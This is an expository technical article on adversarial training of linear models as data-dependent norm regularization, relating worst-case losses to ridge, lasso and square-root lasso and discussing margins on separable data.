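# Adversarial training as data-dependent norm regularization in linear models and deep networks

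## Linear models, norms and worst-case training

Adversarial training fits a model so that its predictions stay accurate when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, on the original training inputs. Adversarial training first moves each training input, within a fixed radius, to the point where the loss is highest, and minimizes the average loss there. Machine-learning researchers use it mainly to defend neural networks. In a linear model, the worst change has a closed formula, and the size of the model's weights enters that formula much as it enters ridge regression and the lasso, two older methods that add a penalty on the weights to the training loss. Computing a penalty takes far less computation than searching for the worst change to every input, so researchers are interested in whether a penalty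 can replace the search.

### Linear models and adversarial examples

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum. For an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and a list of weights $\beta$ of the same length, it computes $\beta\cdot x=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$. In linear regression this sum is the prediction of a numerical target $y$. Least squares, the usual way to choose the weights, minimizes the mean squared error over $n$ training examples:

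$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2 .$$

In linear classification with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the sign of $\beta\cdot x$ gives the predicted class. The product $y(\beta\cdot x)$ is called the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when that prediction is more confident. Logistic regression minimizes the average of $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which falls towards zero as the margin grows. Both models usually include a constant term, which the formulas here omit because changing the input does not affect it.

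An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that hurt this classifier most raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read such images easily.

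If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the weighted sum increases by $\varepsilon(|\beta_1|+\dots+|\beta_d|)$, where $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ are the weights. Although each input moves by only $\varepsilon$, the total shift grows with the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 of them.

Adversarial training builds this kind of change into the fitting:

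$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y_i,\ \beta\cdot(x_i+\Delta_i)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\Delta_i$ is the change to input $i$, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed size of that change. (Papers on linear regression often write $\delta$ for the radius.) The limit applies to each example separately, so all the changes can have size $\varepsilon$ at once. "Adversary" means the inner maximization together with its radius and its way of measuring size.

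*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) organized its treatment of neural networks around this split into an inner maximization and an outer minimization. It credits the form to robust optimization, which seeks decisions that hold up for every value of the uncertain data within a given set. When Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis surveyed the field in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), it already had several theorems showing that a worst-case regression problem is equivalent to a penalized one, so this link predates the work on adversarial examples in neural networks.

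The inner problem has no closed-form solution for a neural network. As Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) note in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, the common approach is to approximate the solution by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and moves back inside the radius if the step went outside.

### Ridge, lasso and square-root lasso

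Penalized training adds to the loss a term that grows with the weights. Three versions matter for linear regression, given here as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) write them in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ridge:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i}(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2\\
\text{lasso:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i}(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|\\
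\text{square-root lasso:}\quad & \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i}(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2}+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|
\end{aligned}
$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. Its value depends on conventions such as a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

Ridge makes all the weights smaller, while the lasso sets some of them exactly to zero. A problem with a single weight shows why. Suppose the best unpenalized weight is $b$. Minimizing $\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2+\lambda|\beta|$ moves $b$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and gives exactly zero whenever $|b|\le\lambda$. Minimizing $\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta^2$ gives $b/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only when $b$ is. With $\lambda=1$, a $b$ of 3 becomes 2 under the lasso and 1.5 under ridge. A $b$ of 0.5 becomes 0 under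 the lasso and 0.25 under ridge.

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) compares the lasso and ridge penalties to forces. The slope of the lasso penalty $\lambda|\beta|$ has size $\lambda$ however close $\beta$ is to zero, so it can overcome a weak pull from the data and make the weight exactly zero. The slope of the ridge penalty is $\lambda\beta$, which shrinks along with $\beta$, so ridge generally makes weights small but not zero. With many weights, a weight is zero at the lasso solution if the slope of the squared error in that weight is smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value.

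The problem can also be pictured geometrically, with a limit on the weights in place of a penalty. With two weights, the set $|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|\le\mu$ is a square standing on one corner, and its corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. The solution is the point where the expanding contours of the squared error first touch the square. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) quotes the remark of Robert Tibshirani, who proposed the lasso in 1996, that this first contact "will sometimes occur at a corner". The corresponding set for ridge is a disc, which has no corners. The lasso solution need not lie at a corner, and raising $\lambda$ can even bring some weights back from zero, as Mairal and colleagues show in a plot for one data set.

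The square-root lasso has the same penalty and so also produces zeros. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010) proposed it in *Square-Root Lasso* because the recommended $\lambda$ for the lasso is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, which is hard to estimate when there are more inputs than examples. Taking the square root of the mean squared error removes that dependence. The gradient of the root is the gradient of the mean squared error divided by twice the root. At the true weights, doubling the noise doubles both the gradient of the mean squared error and the root, so the gradient of the root stays the same.

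### Norms, dual norms and operator norms

A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it scales with the vector, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The $\ell_2$ norm $\|v\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The $\ell_1$ norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. Ridge penalizes the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, and both kinds of lasso penalize the $\ell_1$ norm. The attack on the MNIST classifier could change each pixel by at most 0.25, so it had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25.

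Every norm has a dual norm, the largest value that $\beta\cdot v$ can reach when $v$ has norm at most 1:

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1}\beta\cdot v .$$

For $\beta=(3,-4)$, the $v$ that maximizes $\beta^\top v$ depends on which norm of $v$ is limited to 1. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best $v$ points along $\beta$. It is $(0.6,-0.8)$ and gives $1.8+3.2=5$, the length of $\beta$, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, each coordinate can be set to $1$ or $-1$ independently. The best choice is $(1,-1)$, which gives $3+4=7$, the $\ell_1$ norm of $\beta$. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the absolute values of the coordinates can sum to at most 1, so it is best to put the whole amount on the larger weight. This choice, $(0,-1)$, gives 4, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\beta$. So $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. In general, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) recall in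 *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, $\ell_p$ is dual to $\ell_q$ when $1/p+1/q=1$.

Changing the input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in norm can shift the prediction $\beta\cdot x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, and some change achieves this maximum. Worst-case training therefore depends on the size of the weights $\beta$, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the input change. For $\beta=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the largest shift is 0.5 under an $\ell_2$ limit and 0.7 under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which is also used in the lasso.

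A linear model with one output has a weight vector, and one with several outputs has a weight matrix. The corresponding matrix for a network is its Jacobian $J(x)$, which contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at $x$, with one row per output and one column per input. The Jacobian of a linear model is its weight matrix at every input. A network's Jacobian varies with the input, and $f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\Delta$ holds only for small enough $\Delta$, which limits how far reasoning about linear models applies to networks.

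The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, given one norm for the inputs and one for the outputs:

$$\|J\|_{\text{op}}=\max_{v\neq0}\frac{\|Jv\|_{\text{out}}}{\|v\|_{\text{in}}}.$$

The matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged has operator norm 3 when both norms are $\ell_2$. With $\ell_\infty$ for inputs and $\ell_1$ for outputs, its operator norm is 4, because it maps $v=(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$. Some authors, including Bertsimas and Copenhaver, use "operator norm" only for the $\ell_2$ case, also called the spectral norm. When there is only one output, the Jacobian is a single row, and its operator norm is the dual norm of that row.

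### Two meanings of "equivalent"

Papers often state that adversarial training "is equivalent to" a penalized method. The phrase has two meanings, and apparent contradictions between papers mostly come from confusing them.

Two training problems have equal objectives when they assign the same value to every weight vector. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved a result of this kind in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. Put the training inputs in a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature, and let an adversary change every column by a vector of $\ell_2$ norm at most $c$. Then for every $\beta$

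$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+c\,\|\beta\|_1 .$$

Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the square-root lasso with $\lambda=c/\sqrt n$. This adversary has a budget for each feature across the whole data set, whereas the one in adversarial training has a budget for each example.

Two problems have equal solutions if they have the same minimizer for suitably chosen values of $\lambda$. The standard example is the lasso and the square-root lasso. With two training examples that both have input $x=1$ and have targets 1 and 3, the mean squared error is $(\beta-2)^2+1$. The lasso with $\lambda=1$ then gives $\beta=1.5$, and the square-root lasso gives the same solution with $\lambda\approx0.447$. If the targets are 0 and 4 instead, the lasso with $\lambda=1$ still gives 1.5, but the square-root lasso needs $\lambda\approx0.243$. A matching $\lambda$ exists for each data set, but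 the conversion depends on the data. In general, the lasso's $\lambda$ is the square-root lasso's $\lambda$ times twice the root mean squared error at the solution, as long as that error is not zero. This error is known only after solving one of the problems.

Equal objectives imply equal solutions, but equal solutions don't imply equal objectives. If the objectives are equal, one can replace the worst-case loss with the penalized one in the code and compute $\lambda$ directly from the adversary's budget with the formula, whereas if only the solutions are equal, one still has to search for $\lambda$. The result also doesn't cover the weights during training, so it doesn't justify expecting the same model if either method is stopped early.

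Bertsimas and Copenhaver call an adversary equivalent to a penalty only if the worst-case loss equals the loss plus the penalty for every residual and every $\beta$. By that standard, an adversary with a separate budget for each example is not equivalent to a penalty when the loss is the root of the summed squares. Ribeiro and colleagues study the same adversary and call $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training equivalent to the lasso. They mean that the two have the same solutions, which they prove when the targets are nonnegative, the inputs have mean zero, and the solution is small enough that no prediction can overshoot its target. They also say that there is no closed formula for the $\lambda$ that matches a given $\varepsilon$. Both papers are right under their own definitions. Xu and colleagues use both meanings. Their theorem shows that the objectives are equal for the unsquared error,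 and they extend it to the ordinary lasso by adding that the squared and unsquared versions have the same solutions after a change of coefficient.

Sometimes neither meaning applies. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the objectives differ, the worst-case problem and its natural penalized counterpart may have no solution in common for any positive $\lambda$. So without a proof for the specific problem, it is not safe to assume that a suitable $\lambda$ exists.

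A data-dependent penalty is one whose strength or form depends on the training examples as well as the weights. The ridge penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2$ is not data-dependent, because for given weights it has the same value on any data set. Adversarial logistic regression subtracts $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ from each example's margin inside the loss, so the effect on the loss depends on the margin. If the amount subtracted is 1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31 for an example with margin 0, but by less than 0.0001 for an example with margin 10. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty is harsher than adversarial training, since it does not fade for examples the model already classifies correctly by a large margin. In their MNIST experiments a neural network trained well against an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.25$, while an $\ell_1$ penalty on its first layer was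 already too strong at $\lambda=0.0025$ and left over 5% error on the training set. Because $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ are on different scales, their ratio means little. The stronger evidence is that smaller values of $\lambda$ allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

Adversarial training can have the same solution as ridge regression even though its regularization depends on the data. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses least squares with an $\ell_2$ adversary on Gaussian inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh example at each step. When training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ comes from a fixed-point equation for the ratio between the norm of the weights and the ordinary prediction error, so the adversary's radius alone does not determine it.

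## Computing the worst-case loss of a linear model

For each training example, adversarial training needs the highest loss that any change $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon$ can cause. A linear model's output depends on the input $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$, so we only need to know how much $\Delta$ can change $\beta\cdot x$.

### The worst change to an input

A change $\Delta$ turns the prediction $\beta\cdot x$ into $\beta\cdot x+\beta\cdot\Delta$. Any nonzero $\Delta$ is its norm times a vector $v$ of norm 1, so $\beta\cdot\Delta=\|\Delta\|\,(\beta\cdot v)$. The dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the largest possible value of $\beta\cdot v$, so $\beta\cdot\Delta\le\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. Applying the same bound to $-\Delta$ gives $\beta\cdot\Delta\ge-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$.

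Both limits are attainable. The vectors of norm at most 1 form a closed and bounded set, so some $v$ in it reaches $\|\beta\|_*$, and the changes $\varepsilon v$ and $-\varepsilon v$ reach the two limits. Smaller multiples of $v$ reach everything in between. The predictions that the allowed changes can produce therefore fill exactly the interval

$$\big[\ \beta\cdot x-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*,\ \ \beta\cdot x+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\ \big].$$

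For the common norms one can write $\varepsilon v$ down directly:

| Norm that limits $\Delta$ | Change that raises the prediction most | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\beta)$ | $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\beta/\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon$ on the input with the largest weight, with that weight's sign | $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_\infty$ |

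None of these changes depends on $x$, so for every example the worst case either adds or subtracts the same vector. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked logistic regression on the MNIST digits, they used a single pattern, the signs of the 784 weights.

Random noise of the same size usually changes the prediction far less than the worst-case perturbation does. If each input moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the prediction moves by zero on average, and the typical size of the shift is $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$. With 784 weights of equal size, the worst-case shift, $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1$, is 28 times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap in neural networks on MNIST. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, one trained with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified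 17.9%.

### Squared error

Write $r=y-\beta\cdot x$ for the residual, the part of the target that the model misses. A change that shifts the prediction by $s$ turns the residual into $r-s$. Its absolute value is largest when $s$ has the opposite sign to $r$ and the full size $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, so

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\beta\cdot(x+\Delta)\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

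If the residual is exactly zero, both directions are equally bad.

Take $\beta=(3,-4)$, a residual of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The squared error on the original input is 0.25. The target lies above the prediction, so the worst change to the input lowers the prediction. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the worst change is $(-0.06,\,0.08)$, which shifts the prediction by $-0.5$ and gives a squared error of $(0.5+0.5)^2=1.00$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, which shifts the prediction by $-0.7$ and gives $(0.5+0.7)^2=1.44$.

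Averaging over the training set and multiplying out the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is the least-squares loss, and the last is a penalty that depends only on the weights. The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the mean absolute residual, so it penalizes the weights more when the model fits poorly. When the shift is 0.5, the worst case adds 0.25 to the squared error of an example with residual 0, but 2.25 to that of an example with residual 2. The middle term determines whether the whole expression amounts to ridge or the lasso.

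### Any convex loss

The same argument works for any loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that its graph between two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if $L$ is convex and lower-semicontinuous, then

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\beta\cdot(x+\Delta)\big)=\max_{s\in\{-1,1\}}L\big(\beta\cdot x+s\,\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big).$$

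Lower semicontinuity rules out certain jumps, and any convex loss that is finite for every prediction has this property. The theorem reduces a search over $d$ dimensions to a comparison of two numbers, because the reachable predictions form an interval and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends. Ribeiro and colleagues use a different proof that also covers infinitely many features. They write the loss as the upper envelope of a family of straight lines, find the worst change for each line, and take the highest result. The first step requires convexity, because only convex functions are upper envelopes of lines.

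In two-class classification the loss falls as the margin $y(\beta\cdot x)$ grows, so the worst end of the interval is the one with the smaller margin. The worst change is $-y\,\varepsilon v$, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at the margin minus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. For logistic regression this is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(\beta\cdot x)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big).$$

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed in 2014 mistakenly leaves the label out of the direction of the attack, so it raises the loss on one class and lowers it on the other. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out this mistake in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

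If the loss is not convex, the worst prediction can lie inside the interval. This happens in an appendix where Ribeiro and colleagues extend their formula to principal component analysis, which looks for the direction $p$ along which the data vary most. The loss there is $-(x\cdot p)^2$, which is concave. Their result, $-(|x\cdot p|-\varepsilon\|p\|_*)^2$, is correct as long as $|x\cdot p|$ is at least $\varepsilon\|p\|_*$. With $x\cdot p=0.1$ and a maximum shift of $\varepsilon\|p\|_*=0.5$, it gives $-0.16$, but a shift of $-0.1$ raises the loss to 0.

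Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. Any loss that never increases with the margin, including the count of mistakes, is also largest at the smallest margin within the radius. The robust accuracy of a two-class linear model, its accuracy under worst-case perturbations within the radius, is therefore the share of examples whose original margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, which one can compute without running an attack.

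The formula requires a single output. With three classes, the usual loss depends on two differences between class scores. Suppose the weight vectors of these differences are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the change. Either difference can rise by $2\varepsilon$, but the change $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ that raises the first by this much leaves the second unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about $\ell_1$ penalties in multiclass models, which treat every output as if an attack could change all of them by the maximum amount at once.

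### What it means for the penalty to sit inside the loss

In logistic regression, the term $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ acts on each example through the slope of the loss at that example. If $\|\beta\|_*$ grows by a small amount while the margins stay fixed, the worst-case loss on example $i$ grows by that amount times $\varepsilon p_i$, where

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i(\beta\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}}$$

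is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the worst change. This is why the penalty fades on examples with large margins: with $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$, $p_i$ falls from 0.73 at margin 0 to 0.0001 at margin 10, whereas a penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$ outside the loss has the same slope $\lambda$ at every margin.

Since $p_i$ is always below 1, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, this upper bound is the logistic loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\lambda=\varepsilon$. This makes precise the remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that $\ell_1$ weight decay, the neural-network name for this penalty, is more "worst case" than adversarial training. The bound is close only when the worst change leaves most examples badly misclassified.

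Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that the penalty need not fade, and that adversarial training makes things worse for a model that already underfits. The reason is easiest to see in terms of distance. The margin divided by $\|\beta\|_*$ is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, measured in the norm that limits the change and counted as negative for a misclassified example. The margin after the worst change is therefore

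$$\|\beta\|_*\times(\text{distance}-\varepsilon).$$

Lengthening $\beta$ pushes the loss towards zero for an example on the correct side and farther than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so the penalty disappears, but it only raises the loss for an example closer than $\varepsilon$. Galloway and colleagues use the same algebra to contrast adversarial training, which moves every example by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side, with weight decay, which limits the length of $\beta$ and so the scale on which distance enters the loss.

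### The early comparison with weight decay

Goodfellow and colleagues preferred the inside penalty because of their MNIST experiments, in which neural networks trained well against an adversary but gained nothing from an $\ell_1$ penalty. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unchanged digits, cutting the test error of a network that already used dropout, another regularization method, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs, which Goodfellow and colleagues call statistically indistinguishable from the best earlier result of 0.79%.

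As evidence about penalties in general this is thin, as Galloway and colleagues objected. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a single $\ell_1$ figure, from one trial on a network whose architecture they did not describe, and reported no trial of weight decay on the logistic regression that motivated the argument. Galloway and colleagues ran that missing experiment on the 3s and 7s:

| Training of the logistic regression | Error on unchanged digits | Error under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
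|---|---|---|
| No defence (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty, $\lambda=3.25$ | about 4% | 64% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda=3.25$ | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | about 4% | about 29% |

At roughly equal accuracy on unchanged digits, the $\ell_1$ penalty made the model more robust to an $\ell_\infty$ attack than the $\ell_2$ penalty did, as expected since $\ell_1$ is the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$. Adversarial training made it more robust than either penalty. The values of $\lambda$ must be on a different scale from the one in the formulas here, because with pixels between 0 and 1, an $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda = 3.25$ added directly to the average logistic loss would set every weight to zero.

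Galloway and colleagues nevertheless recommend the $\ell_2$ penalty because of a second attack, which sets a small number of pixels to 1 where the weights are most extreme. This attack quickly reduced the adversarially trained model to chance, although the undefended model withstood it. The $\ell_2$-penalized model held up reasonably well against both attacks. Dual norms explain this too. An attack on $k$ pixels can shift the prediction by as much as the sum of the $k$ largest weight magnitudes, and a small $\ell_1$ norm still allows a few large weights. The result is a reason to choose the norm carefully, but it is little evidence about whether the penalty belongs inside or outside the loss.

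Two of their other complaints are weaker. They object that adversarial training failed at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but a change of that size can turn every black or white pixel mid-grey, which leaves nothing to classify. They also suggest that a large $\varepsilon$ could teach the model to prefer wrong predictions. The corrected formula gives the model no incentive to do this, because for weights of a given norm the worst-case loss always falls as the margins rise.

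### Separable data and the classifier that training approaches

Training data are separable when some $\beta$ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling such a $\beta$ doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so no finite $\beta$ minimizes it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves $\beta$ a step down the slope of the loss, then keeps increasing the length of $\beta$ while its direction converges. In ordinary training, this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible in $\ell_2$ distance from the nearest example.

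Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out what an adversary changes. They used the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. With this loss the penalty can leave the loss altogether:

$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i(\beta\cdot x_i)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\Big)=\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i(\beta\cdot x_i)}\Big)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* .$$

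Taking the logarithm of the worst-case loss does not change where it is minimized, so any minimizer also minimizes the ordinary exponential loss plus $\lambda\|\beta\|_*$. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon$ times the ordinary loss at that minimizer.

Whether the worst-case loss has a finite minimizer depends on the radius $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible distance between a boundary that classifies every example correctly and the example nearest to it, measured in the norm that limits the change. Li and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon>\gamma$, a finite minimizer exists and solves the penalized problem. When $\varepsilon<\gamma$, the changed data are still separable, so the worst-case loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. It then has no finite minimizer and there is no equivalent penalized problem, so the resulting classifier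 depends on the training algorithm.

Gradient descent on the worst-case loss approaches the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|\beta\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i(\beta\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big).$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier for the data after the worst-case perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm under the maximum comes from gradient descent, and the dual norm comes from the adversary. If the adversary is also $\ell_2$, the subtracted term equals $\varepsilon$ for every candidate, so the limit is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary generally changes the limit. As $\varepsilon$ rises towards $\gamma$, the limit moves towards the classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin.

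Consider two positive examples, $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radius of 0.25. Ordinary training approaches the direction $(0.89,\,0.45)$, whose smallest margin under the worst perturbation is 0.224. Adversarial training approaches $(1,0)$, which raises that margin to 0.25. The second feature of the first example equals the radius, so a perturbation can cancel it, and the limiting classifier ignores that feature.

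A lemma in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) gives a quick way to guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is below the threshold. The data stay separable after the worst change if $\varepsilon$ is less than the smallest margin of the ordinary maximum-margin classifier divided by the dual norm of its weights. The test is conservative, since in the two-example case it guarantees separability only up to about 0.42, while the true threshold is 0.5.

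An $\ell_2$ adversary does not change the direction that training converges to, but it can change how fast training converges. Li and colleagues show that if $\varepsilon$ is just below $\gamma$, by a gap chosen to suit the number of steps $T$, the error in direction shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. Choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing $\gamma$ closely. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) similarly shows that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv and Zhu (2022) extend the analysis to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. They show that the product of the matrices approaches the maximum-margin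 direction of the original data, consistent with the $\ell_2$ result for a single layer.

For $\ell_\infty$ adversaries, the proof by Li and colleagues needs step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. Ignoring constants, 784 pixels would require steps of about $10^{-12}$, which is too small to be practical. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove this restriction for logistic regression. On data that stay separable after the worst change, they show that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the same direction, and that the remaining distance after $t$ steps is at most a constant times $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. On their two-example data set above, the distance divided by this rate tends to 1, so no faster rate holds in general. If the limiting ratio already held, the distance would be about 0.19 after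 a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so a model trained for a realistic time can still be some distance from the classifier the theory describes.

In ordinary training, a large step size suited to the number of steps $T$ can reduce the logistic loss at a rate of about $1/T^2$, after an initial phase in which the loss oscillates. Feng and Paudice also show that large steps lose this advantage in $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. For each $T$, they construct a data set on which the worst-case loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed constant whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss on this data set goes up again infinitely often. The data set is a single example with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than the radius. The weights on the small features should be zero, but each step overshoots zero, and together the overshoots outweigh the progress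 on the large feature.

The construction needs about $16T^4$ small features. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the theorem first applies at $T=257$, which requires about 70 billion of them. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all data sets at once, but on any fixed data set the loss still falls at a rate of about $1/t$.

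## Which adversary gives ridge, lasso or another penalty

The norm that limits the change to an input determines which norm of the weights appears in the worst-case loss. How the adversary may divide its budget among the training examples determines whether that norm appears as a separate penalty, as in ridge regression and the lasso, or stays inside each example's loss. In adversarial training, every example has its own budget. In several older worst-case problems, the adversary has one budget for the whole data set and can concentrate it where it raises the loss most. A separate penalty appears when the budget and the loss combine the examples in matching ways.

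### One budget for the whole data set

Put the training inputs in a matrix $X$ with one row per example, and let $r=y-X\beta$ be the vector of residuals. An adversary that adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $X$ turns the residuals into $r-\Delta\beta$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver limit $\Delta$ by an operator norm. They pick one norm, $h$, for weight vectors and another, $g$, for residual vectors, and allow every $\Delta$ that satisfies $g(\Delta w)\le c\,h(w)$ for all weight vectors $w$. The number $c$ is a budget for the entire matrix, unlike $\varepsilon$, which limits the change to one input. Their theorem states that for every $\beta$

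$$\max_{\Delta}\ g(r-\Delta\beta)=g(r)+c\,h(\beta).$$

The two objectives are therefore equal, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is simply $c$.

One half of the proof is the triangle inequality: $g(r-\Delta\beta)\le g(r)+g(\Delta\beta)\le g(r)+c\,h(\beta)$. The other half needs a change that reaches this bound. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a vector $v$ with $v\cdot\beta=h(\beta)$ and $|v\cdot w|\le h(w)$ for every $w$. If $g(r)$ is not zero, take

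$$\Delta=-\frac{c}{g(r)}\,r\,v^\top ,$$

which moves example $i$ by $-c\,r_i/g(r)$ times $v$. Then

$$r-\Delta\beta=\Big(1+\frac{c\,h(\beta)}{g(r)}\Big)\,r ,$$

and the size of this vector is $g(r)+c\,h(\beta)$. The change is within the budget, because $g(\Delta w)=c\,|v\cdot w|\le c\,h(w)$. If the model fits every example exactly, any vector $u$ with $g(u)=1$ can replace $r/g(r)$.

The worst matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector $v$. Each example moves along $v$ by a distance proportional to its residual, so an example that the model fits exactly does not move.

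The theorem also holds when $g$ is only a seminorm, which may be zero for some nonzero vectors. Bertsimas and Copenhaver use this for matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table such as viewers' film ratings. There $g$ measures the error on the known entries only, and the unknown is a matrix instead of a weight vector. A suitable adversary then gives the usual penalty for this task, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

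### Robust least squares, the lasso and support vector machines

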